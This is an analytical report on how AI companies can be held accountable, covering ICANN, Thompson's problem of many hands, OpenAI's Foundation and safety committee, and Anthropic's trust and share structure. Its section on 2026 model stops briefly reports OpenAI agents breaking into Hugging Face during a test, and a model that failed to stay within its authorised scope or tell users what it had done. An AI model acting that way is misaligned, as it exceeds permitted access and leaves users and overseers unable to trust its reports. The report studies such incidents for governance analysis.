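*ICANN Inc* classifies ICANN as fundamentally a private corporation. The public can normally hold such corporations to account through members or shareholders, by switching to competitors, or through courts and regulators. The paper concludes that none of these applied to ICANN. ICANN instead gave the public more opportunities to comment and take part, but consultation does not count as accountability in Bovens's sense.

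Treating ICANN as a public body would not have solved the problem either, because it would have raised the expectation of public oversight without providing anyone to carry it out. *Accountability challenges confronting cyberspace governance* quotes an earlier finding that few courts, legislative committees, auditors or ombudsmen can hold such internet bodies to account.

People can also trust an organisation too much because of its label. A law might exempt nonprofits from safety audits because they have no shareholders to enrich. The foundation in the example would qualify. If the exemption extended to organisations that a nonprofit controls, the foundation's company would also qualify, even though the rule against distributing profits would not apply to it and its investors stand to profit from an early release.

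The label "independent" also needs checking, because an organisation can be separate from the companies it deals with and still depend on them for income. Investors and the government relied on private credit rating agencies to judge how risky securities were. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) recounts how the agencies gave their highest rating to some of the riskiest mortgage securities before the financial crisis of 2007. Investment banks pressed them relentlessly for high ratings, and rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse.

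### The problem of many hands

Describing the organisation as a hybrid would mean examining how the foundation, the company, the investors and the ministry each contributed to a decision. But when a description includes everyone, it can be difficult to hold anyone responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible.

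Thompson rejected two common solutions. Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is at the top, even if that person could not have prevented the outcome. Collective responsibility holds the whole organisation responsible, so all its members are equally guilty or equally excused. He preferred to judge each person by whether their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion.

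Under these tests, ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive who rewards speed should expect some staff to cut corners, and so cannot plead ignorance when they do. Nor is it an excuse that someone else would have done the same. If the foundation's board says the investors would have forced the release through anyway, and the investors say the same of the board, accepting both excuses would leave nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had the other sufficient causes been absent.

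Thompson later applied this reasoning to the 2010 explosion of an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. BP's engineers got permission to use riskier pipes than the company's standards allowed. Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws, and Transocean, which operated the rig, skipped a certification that might have revealed the problems. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge. Several government agencies had oversight duties, but none had overall authority.

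Thompson argues that the harm may exceed the sum of the individual faults, even after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it. He proposes making particular people responsible for how an organisation is designed. They would look for weaknesses in its structure and correct them or recommend changes. If they neglected this, it would be clear whom to blame for the next disaster. Thompson admits that this involves more people, but it gives them precise duties.

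BP, Halliburton and Transocean were all ordinary companies, so the problem of many hands can arise without mixing sectors. A hybrid can make it worse, however, because the people involved may answer to different forums. A court might question the company's directors, while a charity supervisor questions the foundation's board and a parliamentary committee questions the ministry. Each group might tell its own forum that the others were to blame.

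Some writers prefer to share responsibility widely. Behn (2018) proposes a "web of mutual and collective responsibility" for education, in which parents, students, legislators and taxpayers answer for results along with the schools. This may encourage parents to help with homework, but it would not work for a decision that someone has to make within two weeks. Thompson objects that when everyone is said to be responsible, nobody is likely to act.

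### Multiple accountabilities disorder

Even if one organisation clearly has a duty, the people it answers to may want incompatible things. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, argues that this is partly because they mean different things by "accountability". He distinguishes five meanings, which the table applies to the AI company in the example. He uses two terms differently from how they are used here. His "liability" covers any consequence, not only legal ones, and his "responsibility" means following rules.

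| Koppell's term | What people ask | What they might want from the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did it reveal what it did? | To publish the tester's finding |
| Liability | Did it face consequences? | To dismiss managers after a harmful release |
| Controllability | Did it do what those in charge wanted? | To follow the foundation's instructions |
| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? | To obey the law and professional standards |
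| Responsiveness | Did it meet people's needs or demands? | To release the model that customers are waiting for |

The company cannot satisfy all of these demands. If the foundation orders a delay, obeying will disappoint the customers. Publishing the full finding would be transparent, but might show criminals how to attack a hospital. Koppell calls it "multiple accountabilities disorder" when such conflicting expectations make an organisation less effective. His case study is again ICANN, whose leaders struggled with conflicting expectations throughout its first four years.

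The conflict continued after Koppell wrote. The Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, suggested that ICANN should answer only to registries and registrars, the businesses that maintain and sell domain names. The trade association NetChoice objected that this would leave out other businesses, internet users and public interest advocates. It thought the problem was that stakeholders lacked a consistent way to challenge ICANN's decisions, not that there were too many of them.

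If NetChoice was right, the remedy is a better forum rather than fewer people to answer to. The conflicting demands also may not have done much harm. Crocker's *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI's ICANN Accountability Concerns* reproduces an article in which two critics of ICANN granted that it had made "no major missteps" in 16 years. This may be because the US government still had some authority over ICANN throughout that time. NetChoice called this an "accountability backstop", and like the two critics, it feared what would happen once that authority ended.

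ICANN is therefore weak evidence that conflicting demands necessarily stop a hybrid from working, but it suggests that a hybrid needs someone who can decide between them. In the AI example, the foundation's board might do this, and an outside regulator could decide which findings the company must publish and which it may keep confidential.

### The case for keeping the sectors apart

Binary classification has advantages despite these gaps. A regulator can check in minutes whether an organisation is a registered company, but working out how far it is a business and how far it is a charity may require reading shareholder agreements and grant contracts. The organisation's lawyers can dispute that assessment, and its managers can emphasise the charity to the public and the business to investors. A simple rule may therefore prevent more harm than a precise one that regulators can't enforce.

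The other main argument, a democratic one, is that voters can remove a government that sets bad safety limits but not a foundation's board or a company's chief executive. If foundations and companies share the work of government, officials can also blame them for failures. Radu's findings support this worry. Where industry had helped write the strategies and oversee the results, she found it increasingly hard to separate policies in the public interest from those that served market dominance.

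Clear boundaries can also keep conflicting tasks apart. Before the Gulf oil spill, one US agency had to both promote offshore drilling and regulate its safety. It granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations. Thompson attributes some of this to corruption, but thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed regulation even if the officials had been honest. The government later split the agency into three parts.

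Defenders of the hybrid picture can accept much of this and still point out that the drilling agency belonged wholly to the state. Its two tasks conflicted, and the government resolved the conflict by separating the tasks rather than the public and private sectors. Under the hybrid picture, a company that both sells a model and decides whether it is safe can also separate those tasks, for instance by giving the final decision on safety to people whose pay does not depend on sales.

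Keeping the state apart from industry also makes it harder for regulators to get the knowledge they need. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but accepts that "knowing more may require depending more". Most of the people who understood offshore drilling well enough to regulate it had worked with those they were regulating. AI presents the same difficulty. Cibralic and colleagues note that private firms carry out most of the leading research, and Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro note that public institutions struggle to recruit experts. A ministry that refused all help from industry would be independent but might not know what to test for.

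One of Thompson's answers is a citizens' advisory council, whose members would give more weight to the people a failure might harm and be more willing to challenge the experts. Alaska got one after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Such a council would add a check without replacing the elected government, which could still set the limits and answer to voters for them.

The democratic argument is therefore strong for limits that apply to everyone, and an elected government should keep setting them. The argument is weaker for the decision to stop, because someone inside or above the company usually has to act before a government knows that anything is wrong. For that decision, regulators need to know who actually controls the company, even if finding out takes longer.

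### Assigning duties by activity

Assigning responsibility by function avoids the dispute over labels, and AI safety statutes often take this approach. The company in the example would have to test its model because it trains the model, whoever controls or funds the work. This removes the danger of trusting a nonprofit label. It also leaves fewer gaps, because someone must have trained the model even if the type of organisation is disputed.

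The weakness is that the body that performs an activity may not control the money or the decision. This can happen even inside a government. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a National Intelligence Director, who would be personally responsible for coordinating the intelligence agencies. Congress created the post, but according to Thompson, the director never received enough authority over budgets and staff to do the job.

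An AI company could be in the same position. Its managers may have a duty to test the model thoroughly, but the foundation might refuse to fund another month of tests. They may also have a duty to stop a dangerous release, but the investors might have a contractual right to replace managers who do so. Under Thompson's test, people are less to blame when they have no realistic alternative, so a law that punished only the managers would miss some of those responsible.

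It helps to define the activity more narrowly, because "developing AI" covers running the training, approving the budget, supplying the computers and authorising the release, and different bodies may do each of these. A law could require the company to run the tests, the foundation's board to provide enough money for them, and the cloud provider to cut off the company's access to computers if a court orders it. It could require compensation from whoever takes the profits, or from an insurer that the company has to pay in advance.

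To write such a law, though, the drafters have to know who approves budgets and who can overrule whom. They need to examine ownership, contracts and funding, which is what analysing an organisation as a hybrid involves. This analysis shows who holds power and therefore who should have a duty under functional assignment.

When two bodies both have enough power to act, each may wait for the other. Thompson suggests that overseers on the same level should meet regularly and have a rule for whose view prevails when they disagree. The example needs a similar rule. It could require the company's chief executive to halt the release as soon as a test crosses an agreed limit, and allow only the foundation's board to lift the halt, after hearing from the tester.

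## Can a charity keep a commercial AI company to its safety mission?

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity, and the charity now controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The charity has the formal power to stop that company from releasing a model. Whether it would do so against the managers' wishes depends on the terms it accepted in 2025, the people on its board, and who could take it to court for failing to act.

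### From charity to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could fulfil this mission without building AGI itself, as its president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged on a podcast in 2019.

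Frazier (2025) recounts in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for advanced AI. They created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit in every decision, whether or not it concerned safety.

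In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its employees.

Late in 2024 Altman explored ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, researchers and legal scholars urged the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, to protect the nonprofit's control. OpenAI gave up the plan on 5 May 2025 after talks with both offices.

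In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and dropped its cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It would keep this power even if it sold all the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake. The Foundation's own directors could end this control by giving up the Class N shares.

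The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a financial interest in the company's success. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that grew out of the open letter. A long delay to an important model could lower that value and leave the Foundation less to spend on medical research and its other causes. The directors may still want the charity to be rich, even though the nondistribution constraint stops them from paying themselves out of this wealth.

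### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Neither attorney general went to court to block the recapitalisation. In return, OpenAI accepted about twenty commitments, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, in nearly the same form, in a statement from Delaware. The table lists the commitments that matter most for safety, with their clause numbers in the California memorandum.

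| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' reasons (8) | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money or any other interest | What counts as a safety or security issue |
| Approval (9) | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve company actions relating to safety and security | The wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published |
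| Information (10) | The committee's chair may attend all company board meetings and receives the directors' papers | Whether the chair learns of problems that never reach the company's board |
| Halting a model (11) | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it | Whether it can also halt training |
| Resources (13) | The company must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | How much the Foundation has asked for |
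| Oversight (18, 19) | Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes | Whether OpenAI must report a particular incident or halt |

Clause 8 is the strongest of these. The directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to weigh shareholders' interests, but under this clause they may not consider those interests at all. If a delay would protect hospitals from attack but cost the company a billion dollars in subscriptions, the directors must ignore the lost revenue when deciding whether to delay.

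The directors may still decide to release the model, because Clause 8 rules out only one reason for doing so. A director could sincerely believe that the release would speed up medical research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, and both are arguments about what benefits humanity.

A model can do harm before anyone releases it, so it matters whether the committee can stop training as well as releases. Clause 9 covers the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee could refuse to approve a dangerous training run. But the specific power in clause 11 refers only to releases. The committee might have to win a dispute over its authority before it could make the company stop training.

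The attorneys general see more of the company's legal structure than of its models. California's attorney general gets three weeks' notice of a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. He can use that time to investigate and perhaps sue, but he has no veto. He can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense, but the clause that allows this does not cover experts to examine a dangerous model.

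The critics consider these terms weaker than the ones they replaced. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who signed the open letter, told Frazier that OpenAI had a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest over profits, and that the May 2025 plan would not preserve it by default. The final agreement kept that obligation for safety and security but not for the company's other decisions. The obligation therefore covers a decision about a military contract or a chatbot for teenagers only if that decision counts as one about safety or security.

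### How a stop decision would work

Suppose the earlier example happened at OpenAI, and two weeks before a new model's release, a tester found that it could help people break into hospital computers.

At OpenAI, staff usually propose a halt. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a faster procedure for emergencies during training. A serious alert from its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

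Management can hold the model back without asking anyone outside the company, and the committee can halt a release that management wants. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having final authority over releases, but the memorandum gives it no power to force the company to release a model.

The memorandum gives neither the managers nor the investors the power to overrule the committee. The Foundation's full board might be able to, because the committee is part of it and gets its authority from a board resolution of September 2024. The memorandum allows changes to that authority if the attorney general is told beforehand. The Foundation's board can also remove the company's directors if they ignore the committee.

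The Foundation could sue the company for breaking the contract that gives the committee its approval right, although most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court. The hospitals cannot sue under the memorandum, because it applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so they would have to rely on other law.

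OpenAI's charter also promises that if a careful project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to explain how it would carry this out. Keeping the promise could cost the company most of its expected profits, so the Foundation would find it much harder to enforce than a delayed release.

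### Who stopped the models in 2026?

The best evidence that the Foundation has acted is the May 2026 testimony of Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

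Kolter's testimony shows that the committee does more than receive reports. Delaying a single model is also much easier for staff to accept than the dismissal of a chief executive, so the committee may be able to use this power where the 2023 board failed. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long or at what cost. Managers who agreed to wait a few days might resist a six-month delay.

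Much larger stops followed in the summer. In July, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

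OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The large run restarted on 28 August, and by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

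Neither post mentions the Foundation or its committee. Both describe the decisions as the company's own, and the teams named in the emergency procedure all work for management. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, but that investigation concerns an event that had already happened.

The same pattern appears in late September, when OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The company had just added two other models to its range, so it still had new products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* also mentions a temporary halt in training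 some of the most advanced models that week, after security concerns.

The public record shows that management stopped models in August and September, but not that the Foundation ordered any of these stops. The committee may still have been involved. It could have ordered a stop without the public learning of it, since its two earlier delays became widely known only because Kolter had to testify. Managers may also have held a model back because they expected the committee to refuse it. A list of the committee's meetings and decisions would show whether either happened. The company's first annual public report on its mission, due in the autumn of 2026, would be a natural place to publish that list.

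The committee's role matters most when the company wants to lift a halt. The Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level but did not specify which safeguards would allow work to continue. OpenAI had promised to specify them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that the company had not updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI therefore worked out the safeguards while Astra was on hold, then judged that Astra met them. An outside check would have been useful at this point, but it is not publicly known whether the committee provided one.

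It is also unclear what the committee knew before the break-in. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. The committee's right to halt a release would not have helped if nobody had told it about the problem.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Any other directors on the committee must therefore sit on both boards.

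Christiano is a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at the company on making AI systems behave as intended, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Jordan News reported that he has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government body that evaluates advanced models, where he will take no part in model evaluations or matters concerning OpenAI.

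The agreements required a second director who serves only the Foundation, and his appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. Until then, Kolter had been the only such director. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

In theory, the overlap should matter least for safety. On safety issues, clause 8 requires a company director to consider only the mission, which a Foundation director has to serve anyway, so the two roles don't conflict. But the same people may have to decide whether an issue concerns safety. If they treat the speed of a product launch as an ordinary business matter, the shareholders' interests count again.

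The overlap also makes it harder to know whether the Foundation agrees with the company or hasn't considered the question separately. In Bovens's terms, the forum and the actor are largely the same people, so holding the company to account means that nine of the eleven must question decisions they may have helped to make.

Some directors have further interests. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. These interests make the directors less likely to welcome a long halt, though they do not prove that anyone put money before safety.

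The two groups of critics disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. The mission description in the nonprofit's tax filing once included the word "safely", which OpenAI removed around the time of the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission, but Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with its promise to leave the mission unchanged.

The second view is legally more convincing because the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the summary in its tax return. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also describes the nonprofit's purpose as including the safe development of AGI. The deletion may still reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it did not release the directors from their duty.

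Not For Private Gain expresses more concern about the Foundation's resources. It found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, and the committee consists of part-time directors. The Foundation also had no chief executive. This is hard to blame on the law, because clause 13 gives the Foundation's board the final decision on what support it reasonably needs from the company. Either the board has not asked for more staff or OpenAI has not announced them.

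When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it defended its governance in general terms. It argued that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions make that governance stronger, and credited the attorneys general with improving the framework. Taylor gave a different impression in court, where he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The safety researchers do work at the company, but his description leaves out the committee's power to halt a release. If most directors think of the Foundation mainly as a source of grants, they may be slow to use that power.

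### Who can enforce the charity's purpose?

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018, sued to hold the company to its safety mission. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a binding obligation to use gifts for a charitable purpose, by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also wanted the two men removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

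OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. They also argued that he had sued too late, since he had three years to sue after learning of a breach, his direct donations had stopped in 2017, and OpenAI had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk dated the breach to 2023, when he says a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to drop its original cap on profits. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, twice refused to end the case over timing because the sides disagreed about the facts.

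In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk promised to appeal, but Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact rather than law.

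The verdict settled very little about who may enforce a charity's purpose, because the jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. It did expose a practical problem for donors. A charity can move towards business over many years, as OpenAI did. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to point to, but one who waits until the change is complete may miss the deadline to sue.

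Although the lawsuit failed, the trial was still useful as a form of accountability because Kolter and Taylor had to answer questions under oath. Most of what outsiders know about how the committee has used its powers comes from the lawsuit.

A charity that controls a company also answers to the state, through the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in the state. Voters elect both officials.

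Like Hwang and Lund, Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources for this. He wants Congress to create a federal charter for AGI developers, with a single authority to approve their structure. But a federal authority would have the same trouble as the states if it could review a company's structure but not the tests of its models.

California's attorney general may also have mixed motives. The memorandum refers repeatedly to jobs and tax revenue, and its first clause keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. An official who wants the company to stay has a reason to avoid confronting it, even if he takes its safety mission seriously.

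The California attorney general already has an opportunity to use these powers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the attorney general's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident. It could ask what the company's directors considered when testing continued after the warning in June, and whether anyone told the committee. If the directors weighed what a delay would cost shareholders, they would have broken clause 8, and the attorney general could go to court without having to meet the requirements Musk faced, which were to prove that he was a donor and that he had sued in time.

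## Can a public benefit charter and a trust keep an AI company to its mission?

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) gives no official a role like that of the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI, and no charity controls Anthropic. Anthropic's mission depends on a legal duty that only shareholders can enforce and on a trust that elects some of its directors. Its seven founders hold a special share that gives them more votes than all other shareholders combined on most matters. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026.

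### What the directors owe

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit written into the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, gives its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

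The duty gives directors more freedom to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter as an example in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors had to sell to him even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have weighed his suitability against the price. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could hold back a dangerous model without wronging the shareholders, even if doing so lost the company a lot of money.

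They could also release it, because the statute doesn't rank the three interests. (OpenAI's directors, by contrast, promised to ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions.) A director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. In the hospital example, directors who studied the tester's finding and released the model anyway, believing that the hospitals could fix the weakness in time, would probably be safe from a lawsuit. Directors who never asked to see the finding would lose this protection, so the law gives directors more reason to look at the evidence than to act on it.

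The statute protects directors in two other ways. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so someone with a fortune in Anthropic stock can still count as disinterested. If a director has no conflict, failing to balance the interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate sets a stricter rule. This matters because Delaware companies can free their directors from paying damages for honest mistakes.

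At least every two years, a PBC must also send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. It must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of them. The directors choose the objectives and standards themselves, so a board could aim to publish more safety research and truthfully report success in a year when the company also released an unsafe model. The law requires neither an outside check nor publication, although a company can bind itself to both.

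### Who can sue

Under the current statute, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each. At that price, the $2 million test takes only about 24,100 shares, while the 2% test takes about 265 million, worth roughly $22 billion. That is more shares than the prospectus lists for any of the founders. The 2% test applies only to outstanding shares, which were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company's valuation of about $1.5 trillion also included employees' options and similar rights, and 2% of that would be $30 billion.

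Before the listing, only the 2% test applied, and very few investors could have met it. Now a modest pension fund could sue, or a hundred people with $20,000 of stock each. They must still meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, such as having owned shares when the directors made the decision. They must also overcome the directors' protection, which the listing did not weaken. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic gives up too much profit for safety can use the same right.

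The hospitals and their patients cannot sue to enforce the company's public benefit purpose. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Victims would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Those groups cannot sue to enforce Anthropic's public benefit purpose unless they own enough stock.

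Anthropic conceded this weakness when it announced its trust in 2023. It argued that the legal form lets directors consider the public but makes them directly accountable only to shareholders, who are still the forum in Bovens's terms.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's AI company xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. OpenAI adopted the status in October 2025. The few other listed PBCs are much smaller, among them the insurer Lemonade, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021, eight years after it went public. They offer little guidance on what happens when a public benefit conflicts with financial interests worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

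### The trust, the founders and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply the accountability that the legal form lacks. It has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and have no financial interest in Anthropic's success. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four who held seats in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

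The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets it elect directors. Most accounts say that the trust elects four of the seven directors, a majority. According to the Associated Press report, however, the trust elects three directors outright and can only nominate someone for the seventh seat. Nobody can fill that seat or remove its holder without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

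The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Their ordinary shares would not have given them this control, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Founder LLC holds the Class F share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders could therefore outvote Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes.

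| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Elect and remove three directors, and nominate a fourth | Order a halt, dismiss the chief executive, or fill the seventh seat alone |
| The founders (Class F) | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and so elect three directors | Vote on the trust's directors |
| The nominating committee | Approve or block the appointment or removal of the seventh director | Put its own candidate in the seat without the trust |
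| The board | Halt a release or replace the chief executive by majority vote | Ignore any of the three interests it must balance |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | Cast the remaining 49.9% of the votes | Outvote the founders while they are united |
| Employees (Class E) | Vote on certain limited matters | Vote on ordinary business with these shares |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Share in the company's profits | Vote, except where the law requires it |

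Because others control the vote, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have a fully independent nominating committee. It is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the audit and compensation committees consist only of independent directors. But the nominating committee matters most for safety, because it helps choose who has the deciding vote on the board.

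The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both. They can press managers for test results and bring a problem to the full board, but they have only two of its seven votes, so they cannot stop a release on their own. The published accounts of the committee mention no separate power to block one.

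### A disagreement over a release

Suppose the tester's finding about hospital computers concerns an Anthropic model due for release in two weeks. The trustees want to hold the model back, but the founders want to release it.

The trustees can start by advising the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, which CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes as part of the trust's role. They cannot overrule managers who ignore the advice. NDTV Profit explains that the trustees also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, because the trust acts only through the directors it elects.

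The trustees would therefore turn to their three directors. Those directors don't have to obey, since their duty is to balance the three interests. The trust can replace any who refuse, but finding new directors within two weeks would be hard. Even if all three vote to halt the release, the three directors elected by the founders can vote against them, which leaves the decision to the holder of the seventh seat.

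If the seventh director sides with the trust, the board can halt the release, and can dismiss the chief executive if he resists. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove the directors who voted for the halt. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the halt fails, and the trust cannot remove that director unless the nominating committee agrees.

The seat could also be empty, as it was in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the director who held it had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. It also says that the company's certificate at the time let the chief executive break a tied vote. If that rule survived the public offering, the founders would win a tied vote while the seat is empty. The nominating committee could then help the founders by rejecting every candidate the trust proposes.

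The trust can keep the founders from choosing a majority of the board, but it cannot choose a majority itself. Much depends on a director whom both the trust and the founders have accepted, probably long before the dispute. This gives some protection, because such a director may well listen to the safety committee, but less than the description "the trust elects a majority of the board" suggests.

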